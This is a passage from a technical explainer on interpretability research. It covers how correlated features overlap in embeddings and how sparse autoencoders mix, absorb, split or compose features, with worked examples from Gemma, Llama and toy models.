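On the Wikipedia data, 200 dimensions produced visible clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, clustered by meaning. A word's position near related words therefore doesn't show that the embedding stores that word accurately.

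January shares more blocks with December and February than with August, and PCA on the raw word counts already places the names of the months in a circle in calendar order. A network with 1,000 dimensions learned directions that formed the same circle, and no two months were perpendicular. A linear readout still explained 98% of the months' variance.

Seasonal words lay near the months they co-occur with. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network returned about 0.2 for it instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "day" raised that output, and the rest of the block improved the reconstruction of "Christmas" in 81% of the validation blocks that contained it. The contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel, so a text that lists every month does not trigger "Christmas". "Beatles" depended on context even more. The network explained over half of the variance of "Beatles"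 in real blocks but almost none when the word stood alone.

### When overlap is noise

In the older picture, overlap between features is harmful. When features are sparse and independent, knowing which other features are in an input doesn't help predict whether a given feature is present, so their interference is noise. A network does best to keep the dot products small or negative and let the ReLU remove what interference it can. In the 2022 experiments, networks trained on independent features arranged them in opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proved that features in toy models organize into such regular arrangements once they use up the available capacity.

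Constructive interference requires correlated features whose variation is concentrated in a few components. It is most useful when the embedding is narrow or weight decay is strong. When there are nearly as many dimensions as features, the network can use perpendicular directions, and neither strategy is necessary.

A single network can use different strategies for different words. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU to reach that level. Frequency also affects how wide the embedding can get before a group of words loses its geometric arrangement. As Prieto and colleagues widened the embedding, the months stopped forming a circle and became nearly perpendicular to one another, while the rarer Roman numerals still lay in order. Larger blocks of text, which contain more related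 words, increased the share of the network's output that a linear readout could reproduce.

The two groups of experiments seem to conflict on large sets of correlated features. In the 2022 experiments, the ten features in each set were nearly perpendicular to one another, whereas related Wikipedia words bunched together. The likely reason is that each set of ten had ten dimensions available and the values within it were independent, so merging the features would have lost information, while the Wikipedia network had to fit 10,000 words into a few hundred dimensions. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete mathematical account of when each strategy dominates. Shi and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the data and the training objective, not on correlation alone.

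### Both difficulties at once

Constructive interference makes features harder to separate. Co-occurrence already makes two features' directions hard to estimate, and it can also cause training to place those directions close together.

In the salt-and-pepper sample, co-occurrence raised the squared error in the difference w₁ − w₂ by a factor of about 39, compared with independent concepts of the same frequency. Neighboring months on a perfect circle are 30° apart (a cosine of 0.87), and two directions that close need 7.5 times as much data as perpendicular ones for the same relative precision. The factors multiply, so a pair that co-occurs like salt and pepper and is only 30° apart would need nearly 300 times as many texts as an independent, perpendicular pair.

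The informative examples may also be weaker, because a text that mentions "Christmas" without "December" has less of the context that usually supports "Christmas". A word that depends on its context can also have a much shorter direction than those assumed for salt and pepper, so the same amount of noise obscures it more.

Some evidence suggests that features that co-occur in language models also tend to overlap. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on a middle layer of Google's small model Gemma-2-2b. They grouped latents that tended to fire within the same stretches of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) across 50,000 documents. They also grouped the latents by the cosines between their dictionary columns. The two groupings agreed more than chance would predict, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier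 given only a latent's column predicted its co-occurrence group better than one given random directions, by 74 standard deviations.

These figures clearly show a relationship, but they do not measure how close a typical co-occurring pair is. They also describe latents rather than features, and a sparse autoencoder that mixes correlated features would create some of this overlap itself.

Overlap can arise even between words that never appear together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings that depend only on how often pairs of words co-occur. They proved that the months' embeddings form a circle when the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. They then deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months, apart from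 the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000 dimensions.

Other seasonal words explain this result. "Ski" co-occurs with "December" more than with "August", and many such words together carry enough information to determine the months' positions. Even if a researcher chooses texts in which two concepts never appear together, the model's directions for them may therefore still overlap because the concepts shared contexts in its training data.

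Karkada and colleagues also derived the components of a month's embedding beyond the circle. The two largest components, which form the circle, vary once over the year. The others vary two, three or more times a year, and their amplitude shrinks as the frequency rises. Neighboring months are close together on the circle, so much of what distinguishes them is in these weaker components. A method that keeps only the largest components will find the season more easily than the month.

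### Groups that should stay whole

The circle of months also raises the question of whether every group of overlapping directions should be split. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) proposed a test for this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They allow a feature to have several coordinates and consider only the inputs on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides them into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise it is an irreducible multi-dimensional feature.

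Latitude and longitude could form a reducible feature, since they may vary independently. A dog's breed could also be reducible, because a dog of one breed is not also of another. A point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), is not reducible in either of these ways. Its coordinates are not independent, because knowing the first leaves at most two possible values for the second. They are not mutually exclusive either, because both are nonzero at almost every point. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, since it gives the same circle.

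Real data rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure two quantities. The separability index is the mutual information, in bits, between a feature's two parts, minimized over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 0.48. Among 1,000 clusters of sparse autoencoder latents from that model, the clusters for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century ranked in the top 28 on a score combining the two indices.

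Under the definition from Engels and colleagues, the correlated pairs from 2022 are reducible even if a network has merged them, because the two values in a pair are independent whenever the pair is present. But reducible groups do not always split into the concepts a researcher has in mind. Suppose the strengths of thunder and rain follow a correlated normal distribution with equal variances. A rotation makes the coordinates independent, as some rotation does for any normal distribution, but the new coordinates are the sum and the difference of the two strengths. The parts would then be "stormy weather" and "more thunder than rain." Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and does not test what a model uses.

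Researchers tested whether two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use a circular representation of the months to answer questions such as which month comes four months after January. They changed the starting month's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the embedding at that word with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole embedding. They took this as evidence that the circle is the basic unit of the computation.

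Later work on a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, suggests that the circle plays a smaller role, supplying the starting month but not the space in which the addition takes place. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, also found a circle at the word for the starting month, but they found none for the answer at the layer where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. The model performs ordinary addition there. For six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result into a plain addition problem, the model usually gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, and never the name of a month.

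A circle can also come from twelve separate yes-or-no features, as the Wikipedia network shows. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches co-occurrence in the data. They trained another network to add integers modulo 113, with each pair appearing only once so that the inputs were uncorrelated, and it still learned circles. Its accuracy was 94% with only the sine and cosine coordinates kept and 3% with them removed. That network needs the coordinates to do the addition, and they are not a compressed record of which numbers appear together.

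Whether to split the months therefore depends on the purpose. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that merging is a failure only relative to the features a method is meant to find. Detecting mentions of December requires a readout for that one month, and the 98% result shows that such readouts can exist even though the months lie on a circle. Changing the time of year in an embedding requires working with the whole plane of the circle, because changing the cosine alone generally moves the point off the circle to a position that corresponds to no month.

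## A sparse autoencoder with too few latents: correlated features are merged

An SAE can merge two features even when their directions are perpendicular and the data contain many examples of each alone. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that this happens when an SAE has too few latents for all the features and a feature with its own latent is correlated with one that has none. The latent for the first feature then also includes part of the second. They call this hedging. SAEs trained on language models almost certainly meet both conditions, since even very wide ones seem to miss features.

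### Two features and one latent

In Chanin and colleagues' smallest experiment, two features have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ in 50 dimensions. Each feature has value 1 when present, and feature 1 is present on 25% of inputs. The SAE has a single latent, which should ideally track feature 1 and ignore feature 2. The researchers varied how often feature 2 appears with and without feature 1.

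To predict what the latent will learn, suppose its value is 1 when feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise. The dictionary column with the lowest squared error is then the mean embedding of inputs with feature 1 minus the mean embedding of inputs without it. The same subtraction mixed thunder into the steering direction for rain. Here it gives w₁ plus a multiple of w₂. The multiple is the rate at which feature 2 appears in inputs with feature 1 minus its rate in inputs without feature 1.

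| Relation | Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | Predicted multiple of w₂ | Can a stronger L1 penalty prevent mixing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | Nothing to prevent |
| Nested | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | No |

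When the features were independent, the trained latent matched w₁, with no w₂ mixed in. The decoder's offset pointed along w₂ with length 0.2, the average value of feature 2. The offset works like a latent that is always active, so it can also absorb part of a feature that has no latent.

In the other three cases, the latent contained w₂ with the sign shown in the table. The mixing affected the encoder and decoder about equally, so the latent both responded to feature 2 and added some of it to the reconstruction. For nested features, the latent's cosine with w₂ was about a quarter of its cosine with w₁, slightly more than the simple calculation predicts.

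The L1 penalty can prevent mixing when the features are positively correlated, because a latent that contains some of w₂ also fires when feature 2 appears alone, which happens on 7.5% of inputs. A penalty of λ = 0.001 was too weak, but λ = 0.1 removed the mixing. Nested features never produce these extra firings, because feature 2 never appears alone. With negative correlation, the encoder contains a negative amount of w₂, which doesn't make the latent fire more often either.

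With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features perfectly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even with the weak penalty. Nested features cause a different problem, called absorption, when the SAE has a latent for each. The general latent stops firing on inputs where the specific one fires.

### Why a small leak lowers the error

Suppose 10% of texts mention a golden retriever, 30% mention a dog of another breed, and the rest mention no dogs. Let the direction for "dog" be (1, 0) and the direction for "golden retriever" be (0, 1). A text that mentions a golden retriever then has the embedding (1, 1).

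To keep the calculation simple, assume a tied SAE, whose encoder and decoder use the same direction v, with length one and no offsets. It reconstructs h as (v · h)v, with a squared error of ‖h‖² − (v · h)². The best v therefore maximizes the average of (v · h)². This average equals vᵀMv, where

M = 0.3 × [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + 0.1 × [[1, 1], [1, 1]] = [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]]

The maximum is at the leading eigenvector of M, which is about (0.96, 0.29).

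| Direction of the latent | Error on other dogs | Error on golden retrievers | Average error over all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true "dog" direction | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| (0.96, 0.29), the best direction | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent lowers the average error by 30%, although it no longer reconstructs any dog exactly. Mixing helps because the error is squared. Tilting the latent by a small angle θ adds only about θ² to the squared error on each text about another dog, but reduces it by about 2θ on each text about a golden retriever.

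If p is the share of texts with only the general feature and q the share with both, the best angle satisfies

tan 2θ = 2q/p

The angle is zero only if q is zero, so any nesting causes some mixing. In this example, the angle is 17°. Swapping the two shares, so that 10% of texts mention other dogs and 30% mention golden retrievers, raises it to 40°, close to the 45° of a complete merger. For the frequencies in the nested experiment (p = 0.2 and q = 0.05), the formula predicts a w₂ component 0.24 times as large as the w₁ component, which matches the trained latent. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 rotates the best direction in the 17° example by less than 0.2°.

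Minimizing the plain length of the error instead of its square would change the result. The average error for small tilts becomes

0.3 sin θ + 0.1 (cos θ − sin θ)

which increases as soon as the latent leaves the true direction. In general, the true direction is a local minimum when the general feature appears alone more often than with the specific one. In an earlier blog post, also titled *Feature hedging*, the same researchers therefore trained SAEs on squared error first and switched to the unsquared error later. They call this "snap loss".

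Snap loss removed the mixing in all the one-latent experiments. It also helped an SAE with 5 latents and 20 features when the 15 features without latents each appeared on about 10% of inputs, but it failed at 15%. It also failed when a general feature always appeared with at least one of its 14 specific features. On Gemma-2-2B, it made no clear difference to reconstruction or benchmark scores. The researchers could not tell whether hedging in real SAEs was too strong for snap loss to fix or too weak to notice.

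### Measuring hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models, whose true features are unknown, by widening SAEs. If a "dog" latent contains part of the golden retriever direction, adding a latent for golden retrievers should remove that part. They calculated a "hedging degree" as follows.

1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens.
2. Make two copies, add 64 new latents to one of them, and train both on the same further 250 million tokens.
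3. For each original latent, subtract its dictionary column in the unextended copy from its column in the extended copy.
4. Measure how much of this change lies in the space spanned by the 64 new columns, and subtract the amount that lies in the space spanned by 64 random directions.
5. Average the result over the original latents.

A positive hedging degree means that adding the new latents shifted the old latents along the new latents' directions more than chance would explain. Chanin and colleagues use only the decoder because, in their account, absorption changes a general latent's encoder but not its decoder column.

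They applied the measure to SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Hedging was far stronger in the narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It never reached zero, even at 65,536 latents, which is 28 times the dimension of Gemma's embeddings.

Across L0 values from about 5 to 200, very low values seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but the effect was small compared with that of width. The choice of layer made no large difference. BatchTopK SAEs showed more hedging than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty suppresses some of the mixing between positively correlated features.

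The hedging degree has no natural scale because it depends on how many latents the researcher adds. At a width of 8,192, it kept rising until about 250 had been added. It also detects only hedging that involves features the new latents learn, so a score of zero would not prove that the old latents were free of hedging.

The earlier blog post has a result that is easier to interpret. The researchers started with an SAE of 64 latents on Gemma-2-2B and added 64 at a time until it had 512. About 40–50% of the change in the existing latents lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size. The share fell as the SAE grew, as expected from hedging, but these SAEs were much narrower than usual.

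Chanin and colleagues also added a single latent to a trained SAE with 8,192 latents. After further training, the new latent fired on references to CSS files, which style web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute often used in links to CSS files but also in links to other things, such as icons. The old latent's feature therefore resembles a general version of the new one's. The example fits hedging well, but the researchers chose the latent with the largest loss out of 8,192, so it doesn't show how strongly a typical latent is affected.

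### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. Suppose it has separate latents for thunder and rain but can use only one per weather report. When a report mentions both, the SAE must leave one out, and tilting the active latent toward the missing feature lowers the squared error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered every feature perfectly. When they lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature, but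 no component of one another. With a correlation of −0.4, the added component was negative, and with no correlation there was no mixing. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

Negative correlations may be the larger problem in language, because most pairs of specific topics rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering with it would also push the model away from Harry Potter, and they suspect that this kind of mixing partly explains why steering with SAEs has been disappointing.

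A larger experiment used 50 features with random correlations, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them exactly. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, especially those for frequent features. Yet the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a lower squared error (2.73) than the *true* dictionary limited to five latents per input (4.88). Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which in this case would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

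Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if a TopK SAE sometimes has to leave out an active feature. The theorem covers perpendicular features and tied SAEs without offsets. It predicts positive mixing for any two features that sometimes compete for a place, but the trained SAEs showed no mixing for independent features and negative mixing for negatively correlated ones. This is probably because the trained SAEs had offsets, which can account for the average contribution of a missing feature.

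The small effect of L0 on the hedging degree may not contradict these results. The hedging degree measures what changes when an SAE gets more latents, but adding latents to a BatchTopK SAE doesn't change how many are active. Mixing caused by a low L0 could therefore persist and go largely undetected.

The right L0 also depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50 features, the cleanest latents appeared at an L0 near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features are active on average. Some mixing remained because half the features still had no latent. Correlation is only one source of error. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later benchmark with artificial features, changing correlation strength had a smaller effect than changing the amount of superposition.

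### Looking for the right L0

Researchers can't count the active features in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training SAEs with different values of L0 and looking for the lowest average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary columns. If one feature leaks into many latents, their columns become more alike. For example, two otherwise perpendicular columns that each have a component of 0.3 along the same third feature have a cosine of 0.09.

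In the experiment with 50 features, the average was lowest at the correct L0 of 11. This remained roughly true when the features were squeezed into 40 dimensions, which forced their directions to overlap. It also held for JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold for firing. Those SAEs settled near the correct L0 without intervention over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

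Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents for language models. On Llama-3.2-1B, the average cosine had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range of higher values. In both models, the sharp rise began just below an L0 of about 200. In a test with over 100 classification tasks, classifiers that could use only a few latents also performed best near an L0 of 200. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate that the correct L0 is 200–250, while most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

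This is good evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the measure is less useful for choosing an exact L0. There may also be no single L0 that is right for all latents. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed to fire too often, while others still seemed to fire too rarely.

The measure also reveals little about any particular pair of features. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs of columns, so one merged pair hardly changes the average. And if a model stores related features in overlapping directions, as the Wikipedia network did with the months, a correct dictionary should contain some pairs of columns with high cosine similarity.

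When the right L0 is unknown, it is safer to start training with it too high. In the experiment with 50 features, SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and decreased gradually to 11 recovered the features. Those that started at 2 and increased to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end. An automatic search for the lowest average cosine worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

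Another option is to train one SAE at two values of L0 at once. The blog post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a test with 20 features, about five of them active on average. One feature was correlated with all the others. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed this feature into the others' latents instead of giving it its own latent. At an L0 of 8, most latents were wrong, though not in this systematic way. Adding the reconstruction errors at 4 and 8 with equal weight gave the shared feature its own latent but left some hedging. With 20 times as much weight on the error at 8, the SAE recovered all the features.

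### Rebalancing a nested autoencoder

Making an SAE wider reduces hedging but worsens absorption. The Matryoshka SAE, designed to prevent absorption, trains nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the embedding without the latents outside it. The inner groups are in effect narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses this design, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

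Hedging and absorption change a general latent's encoder in opposite ways. Hedging makes the "dog" latent respond more strongly to golden retrievers, while absorption makes it respond less. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each group's loss its own weight so that the two errors could cancel.

The first test used one general feature, present on 25% of inputs, and three specific ones, each present on 15% of the inputs that contained the general feature. The inner group had a single latent. With no weight on the inner group's loss, the SAE showed absorption, and with a very high weight it showed hedging. A weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents, although training started from the correct solution in every case.

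The Gemma-2-2B experiments used nested groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, with ten SAEs trained for each setting. The largest group had a weight of 1, and each smaller group's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger group's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest group a weight of 0.32, worked better on several tests than either a standard SAE or a Matryoshka SAE with equal weights. Single latents were better classifiers, general latents split less often into specific ones, removing the latents for one class did less damage to the detection of other classes, and absorption stayed low.

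A test of removing unwanted concepts gave a different result, with better scores when the inner groups had more weight. The test starts with a probe trained on data in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always occur together, and measures how well removing a few latents corrects the probe. Chanin and colleagues expected the results to match those of the test on removing a class, and could not explain the discrepancy.

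A single weight cannot balance hedging against absorption for every feature. When the three specific features were present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs that contained the general one, the best weight Chanin and colleagues found was about 0.17. At that weight, hedging still mixed some of the most common specific feature into the general latent, and absorption still made that latent respond too weakly to the rarest. They suggest learning a separate balance for each latent but have not tested this.

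## General concepts with specific ones nested inside them: the general latent falls silent

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied absorption using the first letters of words. Whether a word starts with S is clear, so missing activations are easy to spot. "Starts with S" is also the general concept in many nested pairs, since every occurrence of "short" is an occurrence of a word that starts with S.

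### A latent for the letter S

The experiments used Gemma-2-2B, which is good at naming first letters. Each prompt gave a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". The researchers took the embedding at the word "dog", before the model answered. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing.

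They then looked for the same 26 features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, clearly stood out.

In every SAE, the letter latents had a lower F1 than the probes. At low L0, the latents were precise but missed many words, and at high L0 they caught more words but made more false detections. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50–100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and for Z it was the lowest available.

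In an SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its cosine with the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

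To see which latents affected the answer, the researchers set them to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for "S" fell relative to its average score for the other 25 letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After they removed the S probe's direction from latent 1085's column, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. Latent 1085, the latent for "short", therefore also carried the information that the word starts with S.

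### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues turned this test into an absorption rate:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. There may be more than one, so keep adding latents to a small probe as long as each raises its F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of removing each active latent on these words. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect beats the next one by at least 1 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
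4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words starting with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including smaller sets they trained themselves on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B. Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0, but showed no obvious pattern across layers. Using a test based on the same method, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later reported a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that SAEs of increasing size on two text-embedding models recovered features at each level of a hierarchy, so greater width may not always make absorption worse.

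The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out words on which the letter latent fires weakly and words for which several latents share the S direction. The method also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changes at the original word have little effect.

### Why silence lowers the loss

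Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for whatever else is specific to "short". Suppose both have length one and are perpendicular. Ignoring other content, "sand" has the embedding w₁ and "short" has w₁ + w₂. Two dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly:

| | Letter latent's column | "Short" latent's column | Active on "sand" | Active on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
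| Separate features | w₁ | w₂ | Letter latent | Both latents |
| Absorption | w₁ | w₁ + w₂ | Letter latent | "Short" latent only |

With absorption, one fewer latent is active whenever "short" appears. This requires the letter latent's encoder template to be w₁ − w₂, which has a dot product of 1 with "sand" and 0 with "short". Absorption changes the letter latent's encoder and the "short" latent's decoder column, but the letter latent's decoder column and the "short" latent's encoder stay correct.

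Chanin and colleagues proved that the L1 penalty favors absorption at every intermediate degree as well. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with encoder templates w₁ − δw₂ and w₂, and columns w₁ and w₂ + δw₁. On "short", the letter latent then has value 1 − δ and the "short" latent has value 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

so the error is zero for every δ. If q is the share of texts with "short" and p the share with other words starting with S, the latent values add up on average to

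q(2 − δ) + p

This sum falls as δ rises, however rare "short" is, as long as it sometimes appears.

In the proof, the second column grows longer as δ rises, which designers usually prevent. If the columns are kept at length one, the "short" latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²), and the two values add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This sum still falls, from 2 to about 1.41, as δ rises from 0 to 1. The proof compares only dictionaries of this form, so it doesn't rule out a better one of another form.

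When both features always have value 1, this is the ambiguity of nested features described in the salt-and-pepper section, with λ = −δ. The sparsity penalty selects the solution in which the parent is silent.

### Varying strengths and imperfect nesting

Chanin and colleagues tested the mechanism on four perpendicular features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. When one of the rare features appeared only together with the common one, the common feature's latent did not fire on inputs that contained both. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

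A BatchTopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but its limit on active latents has a similar effect. In a test with 12 features, each input contained 2.14 on average, while the SAE could use only 2 latents. Absorption lowers the number of latents needed to 1.9, and the SAE learned to use absorption.

If the parent's strength varies, a single latent for both features can't reconstruct every input exactly, so absorption is only partial. When both features had value 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22. At a parent strength of 0.9 it fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it didn't fire. These values fit a child latent that already supplies 0.78 of the parent's direction. The parent's latent adds the remainder but can't subtract an excess, because latent values are never negative.

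The parent's latent can also weaken when the nesting isn't strict. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features, compared with 1 on inputs with the parent alone. In a similar experiment, quadrupling the L1 penalty lowered the latent's activation on inputs with both features from 0.61 to zero. Closely tied features such as salt and pepper could therefore be affected too.

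Since absorption makes the encoder and decoder differ, one possible remedy is to force each latent to use the same direction in both. This removed absorption in small artificial tests, even with ten overlapping features in nine dimensions, though it added some reconstruction error. It doesn't prevent hedging, as the tied golden-retriever latent showed.

### Splitting

Feature splitting also involves general and specific latents, but it doesn't leave unexplained gaps. In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 0, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Adding the second latent to a probe that used only the first raised the probe's F1 by about 0.08. For the letter N, whose feature had not split, each extra latent raised F1 by less than 0.01.

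Chanin and colleagues do not consider such splits a serious problem, because both latents are easy to identify. Bussmann and colleagues are more concerned, because if "punctuation mark" splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, no latent remains for punctuation in general, even though the model may use that feature. They cite a finding that when researchers doubled an SAE's width, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features.

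*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which one latent for fruit replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. In the terms used here, that is a merger of the specific features. If a text mentions k fruits, each with a specific component of length α, and every active latent adds a penalty of λ, then separate latents add λk to the loss, while a single fruit latent adds λ plus an error of α²k. The single latent gives a lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1).

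### Composition

Composition affects features that are not nested. Red things need not be triangles, and triangles need not be red, so an SAE could represent a red triangle with one latent for "red" and another for "triangle". A wide SAE can instead learn a latent for red triangles and activate one latent instead of two. Covering every combination of five colors and three shapes this way takes 15 latents instead of 8. The blog post *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* argued early on that the L1 penalty could produce latents for common combinations.

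A small experiment tested the idea with two sets of two features, like color (red or blue) and shape (triangle or square). Every input contained one feature from each set, and all four combinations were equally common. A network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, with each set on its own axis, perpendicular to the other, and the two features in a set pointing in opposite directions. SAEs trained on these embeddings mostly learned the diagonals, which correspond to the four combinations. This happened when the two features in an input had equal values, and even more consistently when their values were independent. When 75% of the inputs contained only one feature, more SAEs learned the true feature directions, but they still didn't do so reliably.

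In the comments, readers objected that the data did not single out the original axes, so missing them should not count as a failure of the SAEs. The experimenter accepted this criticism, which is correct when the values are equal, because every embedding then lies on a diagonal. The objection is too strong when the values are independent, because the embeddings then fill a square with sides parallel to the axes, and independent component analysis could recover the axes from that shape.

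The L1 penalty nevertheless favors the diagonals. For a square reaching from −1 to 1 on each axis, the latent values add up to an average of 1 if the columns lie along the axes, but only 0.94 if they lie along the diagonals, which point to the distant corners. So when the values are independent, the error comes from the training objective.

### Nested losses

A Matryoshka SAE changes this objective by arranging its latents in nested groups. Bussmann and colleagues summed the squared errors of five reconstructions, made from the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents and from all 65,536.

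Suppose the letter latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is in the last group. On the word "short", the inner groups have to approximate w₁ + w₂ without the "short" latent. Each has a squared error of 1 if the letter latent fires and 2 if it is silent. The complete SAE reconstructs the word perfectly either way, so absorption still means one fewer active latent, but it now raises the loss in all four inner groups. It has this added loss only if the general latent belongs to a smaller group than the specific one.

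Bussmann and colleagues saw the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general female-words latent that still fired on "Lily".

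On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, the two designs compared as follows.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the embeddings explained | 72% | 70% |

Bussmann and colleagues measured composition by training a second, smaller SAE on the dictionary columns of the first. This meta-SAE can reconstruct the columns well if many of them share components, as columns for "red triangle" and "red square" would. It explained 55% of the variance in the columns of a BatchTopK SAE with 36,864 latents and 42% for a Matryoshka SAE of the same width.

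The design led to hedging in the inner groups, slightly worse reconstruction, and about 50% more training time. Using three groups instead improved reconstruction by one measure but increased absorption. Using ten groups reduced absorption slightly further, but the reconstructions preserved less of the model's performance and the latents became harder to interpret. Giving the inner groups less weight also increased absorption.

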